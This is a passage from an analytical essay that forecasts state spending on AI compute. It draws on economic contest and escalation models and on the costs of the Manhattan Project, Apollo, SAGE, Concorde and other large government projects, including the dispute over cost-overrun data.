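Niskanen's result is therefore best read as an upper limit for a bureau that knows its costs and faces a legislature that doesn't. Legislators can compare the cost of an ordinary government computing center with the price of renting the same chips from a cloud company. They have much less to compare a secret military system with, so a bureau running one might come closer to Niskanen's limit.

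### Paying for prestige

In most economic models, buyers want less of a good when its price rises. *The Price of Prestige*, by the political scientist Lilach Gilady, argues that some state spending follows the opposite pattern. It treats flashy space programs, weapons that a country doesn't need and can't maintain, and some foreign aid as Veblen goods. Demand for such goods rises with their price, even when cheaper substitutes are available, because paying a lot demonstrates status. A review of the book by the Independent Institute compared this kind of spending to the US Space Force, which President Trump announced in 2018 as "great for the psyche of our country".

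One way to represent this is to let each dollar of visible spending also produce k dollars' worth of prestige. The actor then maximizes

V × S^a − (1 − k) × S

and behaves as if a dollar cost only 1 − k. If k is two-thirds, spending rises exactly as much as it does with m = 3. If k reaches 1, the formula no longer has a stopping point, and only the fiscal ceiling or political opposition limits spending. That extreme is unlikely to last. Prestige depends on rank, so the second-largest data center in the world brings much less of it, and rivals can copy the gesture.

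Gilady's approach is better at explaining why a state might overpay than what it will overpay for. Paul Musgrave and Daniel Nexon, also political scientists, made this criticism of theories of conspicuous consumption. A state could show off its wealth in countless ways, and most of them never receive much funding. They also thought that calling the costly projects states did pursue extravagant understates how threatened the leaders behind them felt.

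One theory holds that states compete in several "fields", such as military power, science or diplomacy, each with its own measures of success. It predicts that leading states will spend heavily on a symbol when their leadership is in doubt and the audiences they care about have come to treat that symbol as a test of it. Its two cases are the Apollo program and the fleets that China's Ming dynasty sent across the Indian Ocean in the early 15th century. The emperor who launched the fleets had seized the throne from his nephew and needed foreign rulers to acknowledge his reign. In both cases, spending ended after the crisis of legitimacy had passed, partly because the projects had succeeded.

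The theory implies that a prestige motive is strong but temporary, which fits an m that starts high and later collapses. Its main weakness is in prediction. Musgrave and Nexon concede that it may be difficult to say in advance which achievements will take on such symbolic importance. They also chose two famous cases in which a government spent lavishly, so we can't tell from their evidence how often leaders in similar trouble chose something cheaper. The evidence for the Ming fleets is circumstantial because the court records are missing.

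A forecaster applying the theory to AI would watch what foreign audiences and voters treat as proof of leadership. If they judge a country by the quality of its models, a government seeking prestige has reason to pay for frontier training runs. If they judge it by the size of its data centers, the government may build an enormous one and neglect the rest of its AI program.

### How rivals respond to each other

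The economist Gordon Tullock's model of a contest, published in 1980, is the standard way to study spending whose value depends on what a rival does. Two rivals spend x and y to win a single prize, and the first wins with probability x/(x + y). Both lose what they spend, whoever wins. If the prize is worth V₁ to the first rival and V₂ to the second, the first chooses x to maximize

V₁ × x/(x + y) − x

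and the second solves the matching problem. Each stops when another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which gives V₁y/(x + y)² = 1 and V₂x/(x + y)² = 1. Dividing one equation by the other shows that x/y = V₁/V₂, so the rivals spend in proportion to how much they value the prize. Substituting this back gives

x = V₁²V₂/(V₁ + V₂)² and y = V₁V₂²/(V₁ + V₂)²

| Value of the prize to each rival | Spending by each | Total |
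|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.64 and 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.89 and 0.44 | 1.33 |
| 4 and 4 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 2.00 |

If one of two equal rivals comes to value the prize four times as much as before, it more than doubles its spending, and its chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%. The other rival cuts its spending by about a third, because each dollar now improves its chances by less. A determined state therefore raises total spending, even though its rival spends less.

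Total spending in this model is V₁V₂/(V₁ + V₂), which is always less than the smaller of the two valuations. If the prize is worth only 1 to one state, total spending stays below 1 however much the other values winning, because the other has little reason to spend heavily against a rival that has nearly given up. High total spending requires both states to value the prize highly, as in the last row of the table. Raising only one state's valuation therefore has much less effect here than in the single-actor formula, where multiplying V by 4 raises spending 16-fold if a is 0.5.

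*Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations* (Nti, 1999) showed that when the favorite starts to value the prize more, the underdog (the rival that values it less) spends less, but when the underdog starts to value it more, both spend more. In the table's second and third rows, the underdog's valuation rises from 1 to 2, and the favorite's spending rises from 0.64 to 0.89. A government that joins the AI race from behind could therefore raise world spending by more than its own budget, because the leader would spend more to stay ahead.

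V is the difference in value between winning and losing, so a state can value the prize highly even if the only benefit it expects from AI is safety from a hostile neighbor. If coming second is almost as good as winning, as it may be for a country that can rent the winner's models from an ally, V is small and spending on the contest stays low.

*Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations* (2006) showed that adding a contestant increases the total fraction of the prize that contestants spend, though any one contestant may spend more or less than before. Suppose two companies value the prize at 1 and a state that values it at 4 joins them. Total spending rises from 0.50 to 0.89, of which the state spends 0.69. Each company cuts its spending from 0.25 to about 0.10. A forecast that added the state's 0.69 to the companies' original 0.50 would be a third too high, even without a shortage of chips.

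Rivals can also differ in how much they get for their money. Dari-Mattiacci (2013) separates a contestant's motivation from its strength, meaning how far extra effort improves its chances. For AI, an important part of strength is conversion efficiency, the usable compute an actor gets per dollar, relative to the most efficient company. Suppose again that a state values the prize at 4 and a company values it at 1, but the state now gets half as much compute per dollar as the company. This makes the contest closer, so both sides spend more. In equilibrium, the state's spending rises from 0.64 to 0.89 and the company's from 0.16 to 0.22, but their combined usable compute falls by a sixth.

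Experiments partly contradict the prediction that weaker rivals give up. In *Inequality and Competitive Effort*, Fallucchi, Ramalingam and colleagues had pairs of people compete in Tullock contests with unequal resources, abilities or possible outcomes. Total effort was highest with unequal abilities, where the disadvantaged players competed very aggressively. Disadvantaged players did not react this way to unequal resources or outcomes. This suggests that a country with worse chips might spend more than the theory predicts, while a country that cares less about AI might still cut back. The results may not apply to governments, however, because people in experiments decide alone and for small stakes, while a cabinet has to persuade a finance ministry.

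### How profit-seekers can bid past the prize

In Tullock's contest, each rival chooses its spending once, but rivals in a real race can watch each other and keep spending a little more. *The Dollar Auction game* (1971), by the game theorist Martin Shubik, models this kind of escalation. An auctioneer offers a dollar to the highest bidder, with bids rising in steps of five cents. The losers must also pay what they bid, though in some versions the runner-up is the only loser who pays.

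Suppose two people are bidding for a dollar and the loser must also pay. One has bid 95 cents, and the other bids a dollar. As Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) explains, the first bidder can quit and lose 95 cents, or bid $1.05 and lose only five cents if that wins. The second bidder then faces the same choice. At each step, the bidders compare the cost of one more bid with the whole prize, because what they have already bid is gone either way. Both want only to make money, yet together they can pay far more than a dollar. Shubik recommended playing the game at a party, "when spirits are high" and people don't start calculating until after at least two bids, when the escalation has already begun.

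Shubik conjectured that fully rational bidders would also escalate like this. *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2017) disproved this by showing that in any equilibrium where every bidder acts rationally at each stage, given what the others will do, the auctioneer cannot expect to collect more than the prize is worth.

This limit applies to the average, and a single auction can still go well past the prize. In one of their equilibria, once two people have bid, whoever is behind raises the bid each time with probability

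1 − 2δ/v

where δ is the size of the step and v the value of the prize. With five-cent steps and a dollar prize, this is 90%. Starting from bids of 5 and 10 cents, the two bidders together will pay more than a dollar in about 39% of cases, and the winning bid alone will exceed a dollar in about 14%. An observer who saw only one of these long auctions could easily conclude that the bidders had stopped caring about money.

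There are also peaceful equilibria, including one in which somebody bids five cents and everyone else stays out because they expect a fight to use up the whole gain. Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that bidding may escalate in experiments because bidders fail to coordinate on one of the many equilibria, though other researchers blame spite or a reluctance to write off money already spent. Ødegaard and Zheng also found equilibria with three bidders in which the one in last place keeps trying to jump into the lead until the gap becomes too large. That bidder then gives up, and the other two immediately stop.

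Other economists have found conditions that prevent escalation. If all bidders have the same known budget limit, they can work out who would win at that limit and reason backward from there, so they don't escalate. Escalation can also fade if bidders may raise by ever smaller amounts, or if someone opens with a bid so high that nobody else thinks it is worth entering.

AI developers meet only some of the conditions for escalation. They can see roughly what their rivals are building, and each new cluster is a large step. But their budgets differ and aren't fully known, so reasoning that assumes a shared budget limit doesn't fully apply. Losing a race also costs them less than it costs Shubik's bidders, because they can rent out their data centers or use them to serve customers. Several companies can earn money from similar models at the same time, so one company doesn't get the whole prize.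 Escalation is most plausible where the winner takes nearly everything and old investments quickly lose their value.

If companies do spend more than the prize is worth, heavy losses at an AI company don't by themselves prove that its leaders have non-commercial goals. The difference between a state and a company may also be smaller than the single-actor formula implies, because in that formula the company always stops before it spends more than the prize is worth.

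### Why theory can't supply the size or the duration

None of these models contains an estimate of m. A forecaster could try to infer it from what a government spends, but the estimate depends on a. A government that spends nine times as much as a company would in its place has an m of 3 if a is 0.5, and about 7 if a is 0.1. Its m might also be 1, with the extra spending due to a bureau that is good at getting money from the legislature. To distinguish between these explanations, a forecaster would need to know what the last part of the spending earned, and governments rarely publish that.

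The models also don't predict how long a government will keep paying. Most of them treat V as fixed, but a government's priorities can change with an election, a recession or a treaty. How long a program lasts can easily matter more than how much it spends each year. At constant prices, a program that spends nine times a company's yearly budget for two years buys as much compute as the company would in 18 years, while one that spends 3.4 times the company's budget for ten years buys 34 years' worth.

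## The Manhattan Project and Apollo: how high state spending went and for how long

Forecasters estimating how much a determined government might spend usually look at the Manhattan Project, the secret American wartime program to build an atomic bomb, and Apollo, the American program that landed people on the Moon. Good cost figures survive for both, along with papers and tapes that show what the people in charge expected the money to achieve.

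### The Manhattan Project

The US government's first payment for atomic research was $6,000 in February 1940, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Some scientists feared that Germany was working on a bomb and urged the government to speed up. President Franklin Roosevelt tentatively approved an American bomb in January 1942 and gave final approval that December.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) gives the original cost estimate for the Manhattan Project as about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The report that led to Roosevelt's final approval itemized $500 million in costs. By the end of 1946 the project had cost $2.2 billion, about 15 times the original estimate.

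The Army spent much of this money on trying several ways of making bomb fuel at once, because nobody knew which would work. It also skipped the pilot plants that would normally come before full-scale production. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) reports that by the end of 1945, two plants that enriched uranium by different methods had cost $512 million and $478 million, and the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, had cost $390 million. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for only 4% of the total. About 73% of all spending went on "plant", which Wellerstein takes to mean construction and large one-off purchases.

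By mid-1944 the Manhattan Project was spending $100 million a month, and officials still didn't know whether it would produce a bomb in time to use in the war. According to Atomic Archive, one uranium plant had constant operating problems, the other lacked a usable filter, and Hanford was short of uranium fuel. Investors who release money in stages might well have stopped funding the project at this point.

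Most members of Congress funded the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a "blank check". Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* reports that Congress authorized $800 million that year through an innocuous clause whose purpose only eight legislators knew. When Senator Harry Truman asked about the project's expenses, Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him to drop the matter, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

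A year later this arrangement was under strain. Stimson's under secretary, Robert Patterson, warned him of "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress over the project's size and secrecy (Patterson, 1945, *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*). Patterson had just told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far. He had declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee did not object. But one representative, Albert Engel, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson proposed to satisfy him for the time being with a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing, roads and similar items.

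This is very close to the bureau in Niskanen's model. Engel and his colleagues could ask about housing and roads because they knew roughly what those should cost, but they had nothing to compare a uranium plant with.

The reasons for the project also changed. By April 1945 Germany was close to defeat, and the project's original purpose had almost disappeared. Groves (1945), who ran the project, argued in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the bomb should help win the war sooner and that a continued American lead would make the country safer. The spending went on until Japan surrendered. A chart in Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* shows monthly costs and staff numbers falling rapidly after the autumn of 1945, less than three years after Roosevelt's final approval.

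### Apollo

In May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first human into space, President John F. Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back before the end of the decade. James Webb, the head of NASA, told Congress that this would cost between $20 billion and $40 billion.

In November 1962 Kennedy met NASA's leaders to discuss adding more than $400 million to that year's budget. The *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, which Dwayne Day prepared from a tape, records an argument about motives. Webb wanted the United States to lead in space generally, while Kennedy wanted to reach the Moon before the Soviets and thought most of NASA's other work could wait. Kennedy complained about "these fantastic expenditures which wreck our budget" and told Webb, "I'm not that interested in space." He thought spending so much so quickly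 was justified only as a way to show that the United States had started behind the Soviets and then overtaken them.

Kennedy said that if the aim were only to learn about space, he would spread six or seven billion dollars over five or ten years. The budget under discussion was roughly that much every year, so the rivalry apparently made him willing to spend five to ten times as much annually. In the earlier formula, where m is how much more a government values a result, this corresponds to an m of 2.2 to 3.2 if a is 0.5. This estimate is weak because the remark was offhand and the comparison is with scientific curiosity rather than profit, but I know of no better evidence on m from either project.

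In both the Manhattan Project and Apollo, American leaders spent according to what they feared a rival was doing. Wellerstein judges that Germany was never close to a bomb, because it never moved from laboratory work to industrial production. According to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*, the Soviets had not committed themselves to a lunar landing by late 1962, and there was no solid evidence that they had a lunar program. A forecaster who models a security race therefore needs each side's estimate of the other's progress, which can be far too high.

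Kennedy also looked for ways out of the race. Ten days after announcing the goal, he suggested to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that their countries fly a joint mission, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. Kennedy proposed it again at the United Nations in September 1963.

It was also unclear whether more money would have sped up the landing. NASA's head of human spaceflight thought the extra $400 million could bring it forward by several months, but Webb doubted it. Contractors with idle staff wanted to go faster. Boeing, for instance, offered to put 7,000 people on a rocket stage for which NASA had planned 3,900. Webb warned that this kind of acceleration could raise NASA's yearly budget from about $6 billion to $7 billion or more. NASA's later analysis supports Webb's doubt, since the lunar module wasn't ready until the summer of 1969 because of technical problems that money could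 not have solved.

By September 1963 Kennedy was worried about public support. On a tape the JFK Library (2011) released, he said that space had "lost a lot of its glamour". Unless the Soviets did something spectacular, he thought, the only way to defend the program was to present it as a matter of national security instead of prestige, without changing the program itself. Webb told him that NASA needed enough support in 1964 and 1965 "to get over the hump", after which spending would drop.

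Webb was roughly right. NASA's funding peaked in fiscal year 1966, when Apollo received $3.0 billion, and fell from then on. A likely reason is that NASA had to pay for developing the rockets and spacecraft well before it could use them. Reaching the Moon can't have started the decline, because the first landing came three years later. By one NASA count, Apollo cost $19.4 billion over 14 fiscal years, just under the low end of Webb's first estimate. Another NASA count is $25.4 billion.

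### Where the 1% figure came from

The Congressional Research Service compared both projects with federal research on energy technology, which expanded after the oil crisis of 1973.

| Program | Total cost (2008 dollars) | Fiscal years | Peak-year share of federal outlays | Peak-year share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $22 billion | 5 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo | $98 billion | 14 | 2.2% | 0.4% |
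| Energy technology research | $118 billion | 35 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The Congressional Research Service gives 1946 as the Manhattan Project's peak year, while Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives 1944. The shares in the table fit the war years better, because spending can equal both 1.0% of federal outlays and 0.4% of GDP only if outlays are about 40% of GDP. Outlays were that high in 1944 and 1945 but had fallen to about a quarter of GDP by fiscal 1946. Even a full year of spending at $100 million a month would have been only about 0.5% of GDP.

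Carey's figure of 1% comes from a 2017 paper by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, who divided the Manhattan Project's three-year cost of $2 billion by GDP in 1945 alone. The figure therefore measures total spending, although Carey called it peak spending. Average spending over the three years was about 0.3% of GDP a year. Dividing Apollo's total cost by a single year's GDP in the same way would give 2.4%.

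Carey's figure of 0.5% of GDP for Apollo is the share for all of NASA, based on 1966 funding of $4.5 billion and a GDP of $815 billion. It is probably too low even for NASA, since it seems to leave out construction and administration. The reduced budget that Kennedy feared in 1963 was $5.15 billion, or about 0.8% of that year's GDP. Lohn and Musser's figure of 2.2% of GDP matches Apollo's peak share of federal outlays, so they probably confused the two.

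These precedents therefore support a yearly program budget of 0.4% of GDP instead of 1%, or about $120 billion instead of $300 billion in today's US economy. If a final training run takes a tenth of the budget, as in the earlier calculation, the most expensive run would cost $12 billion instead of $30 billion. If training costs keep growing at their recent rate of 2.4 to 3.5 times a year, spending would reach the lower limit only 9 to 13 months sooner than the higher one.

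A cap of 1% is still reasonable for the total cost of something a government builds over three years, such as one enormous computing cluster. Forecasters need to say whether their cap applies to annual spending or to the whole project.

Neither number is the most a government could spend. In 1996 dollars, the United States spent $20 billion on the bomb through August 1945, $64 billion on tanks and $3.3 trillion on the whole war, according to Brookings. The government could have paid several times as much for the bomb if necessary. Apollo took a larger share of the budget, and in peacetime. The cost clearly worried Kennedy, but Apollo too ended after reaching its goal, not because the government had run out of money.

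### Nuclear weapons spending after 1946

The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over the Manhattan Project's plants at the start of 1947. *Atomic Shield*, the official history by Hewlett and Duncan, lists the commission's spending and the number of people its contractors employed. The table adds approximate shares of GDP.

| Fiscal year | Spending | Share of GDP | Contractor employees |
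|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | $318 million | 0.1% | 50,000 |
| 1948 | $463 million | 0.2% | 64,000 |
| 1949 | $632 million | 0.2% | 52,000 |
| 1950 | $671 million | 0.2% | 68,000 |
| 1951 | $954 million | 0.3% | 118,000 |
| 1952 | $1,766 million | 0.5% | 136,000 |

Spending in 1947 was about a quarter of the annual rate of mid-1944, but it then rose every year. The sharpest increases came after the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949 and the outbreak of the Korean War in 1950. By 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission was spending a larger share of GDP than the Manhattan Project had at its peak, and its contractors employed more people than the 120,000 Patterson had reported in 1945. The commission spent $1.08 billion, most of its 1952 total, on building new plants.

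The Manhattan Project looks like the start of an arms race if the data run a few years past 1947, but a forecaster who looked only at 1942 to 1947 would have seen a project that reached its goal and shrank. Once the Soviet Union also had the bomb, the United States was no longer satisfied with just having it and wanted more and better weapons.

The commission's budget also leaves out the bombers and missiles that carried the weapons. Wellerstein notes that these delivery systems accounted for most Cold War spending on nuclear arms. Carey cites a much higher figure for nuclear weapons in these years, 4.5% of GDP. That figure comes from multiplying 30%, the average share of defense spending that went to nuclear weapons from 1947 to 1952, by 15%, the share of GDP that went to defense in 1952. But 1952 was a war year, and in the late 1940s defense took only about 5% of GDP. If the 30% is right,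 nuclear weapons cost about 1.5% of GDP in those years.

That estimate is rough, and it depends on how much of a bomber's cost one counts as nuclear. It still suggests that a 1% cap could be too low for a long military rivalry, even though the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost less than that per year.

### How far the comparison holds

The Congressional Research Service notes that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a single concrete goal, and that the government was the customer for both. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its results had to succeed in the market. Spending on it never exceeded about 0.1% of GDP in a year, but it lasted 35 years.

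A national AI program could resemble any of these. If its goal were to build one system that passed a defined test, spending might rise steeply and then fall, as it did for Apollo. If its goal were to match a rival's compute, it would be more like the nuclear arms race, because the target would rise whenever the rival added more. A program meant to help hospitals, companies and the armed forces would be more like energy research, and officials would find it harder to say when it had succeeded.

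Officials inside a program can dispute even a clear goal. After the 1962 meeting, NASA's leaders wrote to Kennedy that the objective was to become preeminent in all important aspects of space, a view he had just rejected. Officials who define the goal broadly have a reason to continue the program after it meets its original target.

The Manhattan Project's uranium plants could keep producing bomb fuel for years after the Army had paid for them, whereas AI chips need replacing within several years. An AI program would therefore have to keep spending heavily just to maintain its position, and a government that cut its budget as sharply as the United States did after 1945 would soon fall behind.

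The most serious problem is selection bias. People remember the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they worked, and success protected both from cancellation before they reached their goals. In mid-1944, the bomb project was an expensive collection of unreliable factories. If it had failed, it would have cost almost as much, but forecasters would probably not use it as a model for what governments can do. The comparison should also include projects that failed or lost their funding.

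## State projects that overran, shrank or were cancelled

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies project management at Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, has spent decades collecting data on what large projects cost compared with their budgets. The newest study, *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026), compares 11,011 projects of 23 types in 126 countries, worth $4.97 trillion in total. The data include both government and company projects, so the averages don't show whether states do worse.

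The study measures overrun as the final cost divided by the cost estimated when decision makers formally committed to the project, adjusted for inflation. The table shows some of the results. The last column comes from *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024), which used slightly different samples.

| Project type | Projects | Average overrun | Share over budget by more than 50% | Share on or under budget |
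|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% | 61% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% | 42% |
| Defense | 115 | 52% | 20% | 49% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% | 9% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% | 59% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% | 3% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% | 0% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% | 9% |

A few very large overruns can dominate an average. Most IT projects meet their budgets, but the 18% that overrun by more than half do so by 447% on average, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*. Those projects would add about 80 percentage points to the average overrun, more than the 73% in the table, so the other 82% must come in about 9% under budget on average.

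Flyvbjerg and his co-authors describe the worst overruns with a Pareto distribution, in which the share of projects that cost more than x times their budget is proportional to x^(−α). For solar farms, wind farms, pipelines and power lines, they estimate α at 2.63, which means that 16% of the projects that double their budget go on to quadruple it. For all other project types, they estimate α at 0.97, and the figure is 51%. When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average, so past overruns are a poor guide to how bad the next one could be. But 0.97 is very close to 1, and a project's cost is limited by what someone will pay.

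Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the difference to modularity, since a solar farm repeats one simple part many times while a nuclear plant is mostly custom-built. Their test is partly circular, because the four project types they classified as fully modular are the four with the lowest average overruns. If they are right, a data center with rows of identical servers should be easier to budget for than a national program that also needs new chip factories, nuclear power or secret software.

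Dan Gardner, Flyvbjerg's co-author, says in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023) that slightly under half of projects meet their budget, 8.5% meet both budget and schedule, and 0.5% meet both and deliver the promised benefits. The last figure is probably the least reliable, because data on benefits are scarce.

The Olympics have the softest budget constraint in these data. The host promises to cover any overrun, and organizers can't move the opening date or easily drop events, so when something goes wrong they spend more. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* calls this the "Blank Check Syndrome" and finds that every Games with usable data went over budget. Montreal overran by 720% in 1976 and took 30 years to pay off the debt. A government determined to match a rival's AI system by a certain date could face similar pressure to keep spending.

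### The dispute over the data

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attacked an influential early study by Flyvbjerg and two colleagues, which had blamed low cost estimates for 258 transport projects on optimism or deception. They called this a false choice and said the sample didn't represent transport projects in general. They also preferred to measure overruns from the budget at the time of contracting, which is set later and is usually higher than the budget at the decision to build. In 1999, the managers of two large Scandinavian sea crossings had similarly objected to counting cost increases from design changes that politicians approved after the decision to build (*Megaprojects and Risk*, 2013).

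Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018). They agreed that the contract budget is the right baseline for judging contractors, but they wanted to know how well informed the original decision was. They conceded that the sample was unrepresentative, but expected it to understate overruns because well-run organizations are more likely to keep good records and share them.

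Flyvbjerg's baseline is better for forecasting state spending, because forecasters typically start from the budget a government announces and must also predict later political changes to the design.

*Project delivery performance* (Chapman, 2024) examined all 138 major road schemes that England's national roads agency completed from 2001 to 2016. The median overrun was only 2.4%, and the schemes together cost less than budgeted because savings on some more than offset overruns on others. In the later half of the period, the typical scheme came in 6% under budget. Chapman used public data and criticized Flyvbjerg and others for relying on databases that outsiders can't inspect.

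Chapman nevertheless found that 42% of the English road schemes met their budgets, the same share as in the Oxford table. Chapman emphasizes the median project, while Flyvbjerg emphasizes the average, which a few very expensive projects can pull up. The average is more useful for predicting total spending on many projects, and the median for estimating what one ordinary project will cost. Neither is much help in forecasting a single project that costs 1% of GDP, and well-audited English roads are an especially poor comparison for one.

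Researchers also disagree about whether underestimating costs is harmful. In 1967 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that planners underestimate both a project's difficulties and their own ability to solve them, so their ignorance leads them to start projects that turn out well. He called this the "hiding hand" and thought it was typical, based on 11 development projects.

*Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg, 2018) tested the idea on 2,062 projects and found that unexpected benefits outweighed unexpected costs in only a fifth of cases. One was Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which cost 45% more than planned but brought 90% more benefits. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) put average cost overruns at around 40%, depending on the weighting, and average benefits at 6% to 17% below forecast, though only 327 of its 2,062 projects had data on both costs and benefits.

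Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, defended Hirschman with a sample of 161 World Bank projects in which the hiding hand was more common than its opposite. Ika objected that Flyvbjerg had ignored unintended effects and benefits over a project's full life. Flyvbjerg replied that Ika had relied on project supervisors' memories of how well projects had gone, scored on a scale where four of the seven ratings counted as success. He also cited a review of transport projects which found that wider economic effects, where they exist, typically add only 10–20% to the benefits. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, still argued that the evidence against Hirschman's view came from flawed methods.

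Flyvbjerg has the better evidence for bridges, railways and dams, because measured costs and traffic are more reliable than supervisors' memories. His test is little help in judging military computing or basic research, because the 2,062 projects include neither and the main benefits of such work may come decades later.

The Oxford data also can't show when governments abandon projects, because Flyvbjerg and colleagues measure actual cost at completion, which excludes projects that never finished. A forecaster has to look at individual cases to learn when governments stop.

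### Concorde, the Super Collider and synthetic fuels

Suppose a government ignores the money it has already spent on a project. If finishing would cost another C and bring benefits worth B, and cancelling would cost P in penalties and political damage, the government should continue as long as

B + P > C

A large P can therefore keep a poor project going. In 1962 Britain and France signed a treaty to build Concorde, a supersonic airliner, with no clause letting either country withdraw. A new British government wanted to cancel the project in 1964 to save money, but ministers learned that France could sue for damages, which might cost nearly as much as continuing.

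Britain and France had expected Concorde's development to cost £150–170 million, but it cost more than £1 billion, including inflation. In 1973 Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy the aircraft, and other foreign airlines followed. Concorde entered service in 1976 and flew until 2003, but only British Airways and Air France ever operated a regular fleet, with 14 aircraft between them. The treaty between the two countries helped keep the project going but did not make it bigger. An international AI project with strict exit terms might also last a long time, but its partners could still refuse to pay for expansion.

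President Ronald Reagan approved the Superconducting Super Collider, an 87-kilometer particle accelerator in Texas, in 1987 at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion. By 1993 the estimate had passed $11 billion, and foreign governments had contributed much less than the United States hoped. Congress cancelled the project that October, after about $2 billion had been spent and over 20 kilometers of tunnel dug.

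The collapse of the Soviet Union had weakened the argument that the United States needed the accelerator to stay ahead, and Congress was under pressure to cut the deficit. President Bill Clinton supported the accelerator, but not strongly enough to save it. The space station, also an expensive science project, survived in the House by one vote that summer. It already had foreign partners, and Russia soon joined them, so cancelling it would have strained relations with those countries.

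The US Synthetic Fuels Corporation ended after its product lost its purpose. President Jimmy Carter had called the national energy effort the "moral equivalent of war", and Congress created the corporation in 1980 to help companies turn coal and oil shale into fuel and so reduce dependence on imported oil. Its production target was the equivalent of 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. Congress provided for up to $88 billion in support, starting with about $20 billion.

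Congress voted in December 1985 to close the US Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which had committed only a small part of its money. Oil prices had by then fallen by about a quarter from their 1981 peak, and they nearly halved in 1986. The Congressional Research Service attributes the closure to lower energy prices, environmental concerns, administrative problems and a lack of support from the Reagan administration. Reagan had been in office almost five years by the time of the vote, so his skepticism alone did not end the corporation quickly.

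Sovereign AI projects could lose government support for the same reason the corporation did. A government may pay for independence while foreign supplies look scarce or unreliable, but lose interest when those supplies become cheap. For AI, the cheaper substitute could be rented foreign data centers or freely available models.

### SAGE

The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, is the best historical example of a state spending heavily on computing for security. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and had bombers that could reach the United States over the Arctic. American radars were too far apart to detect low-flying aircraft reliably. George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led an Air Force committee that proposed linking many radars to a central computer, which would direct fighters toward intruders.

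According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, computer manufacturers dismissed Valley as a crackpot because no existing computer could process radar data fast enough. Valley found what he needed at MIT, where engineers were building a fast computer called Whirlwind for a Navy flight simulator, but the Navy was about to drop it. In September 1950, Whirlwind displayed an aircraft's track from radar signals sent over a telephone line.

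The Air Force then asked MIT to set up an air defense laboratory. MIT insisted that 28 scientists first study whether the laboratory was needed, and they endorsed Valley's plan in 1951. This was staged investment, judged by technical tests instead of revenue. The Air Force's chief scientist had expected the laboratory to have about 100 people and cost $2 million a year, but it soon had 1,800 people and cost over $20 million a year.

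Building the full system cost much more. Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998) puts the cost at $8 billion in 1964 dollars and says that contractors finished the last of 22 command centers in 1963. Each center had over 49,000 vacuum tubes and used 3 megawatts of power. Dr. Dobb's' *History of Computing #1* gives a range of $8–12 billion and says the total is still classified. At its peak, the project employed 7,000 people at IBM alone, according to Computer History Museum's *How Big Was SAGE?*

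SAGE cost $8–12 billion over the 12 or 13 years from 1951, or roughly 0.12% to 0.17% of US GDP a year. The same share of today's US economy would be $35–50 billion a year. That is no more than OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026, but the US spent that share on SAGE for more than a decade.

By the time SAGE was fully operational, missiles, which it couldn't stop, had replaced bombers as the main threat. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* describes its value by then as questionable, but some sites stayed in service until 1982. The Air Force had already paid for the centers and still faced some risk from bombers, so keeping them running was probably easier to justify than building them again would have been. A cheaper system that shared radars with civilian air traffic control eventually replaced SAGE.

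SAGE also had benefits beyond air defense. It helped IBM master a new type of computer memory, which IBM then used in commercial machines. It also brought modems into wide use, and the electronics industry around Boston grew. The Air Force's chief scientist had predicted this growth when persuading MIT to take part, so SAGE isn't a pure case of Hirschman's hiding hand.

### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

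In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers. The computers were meant to draw conclusions from large stores of knowledge, understand ordinary language and run many processors at once. The government spent about ¥54 billion (roughly $400 million), around half of what planners had originally discussed.

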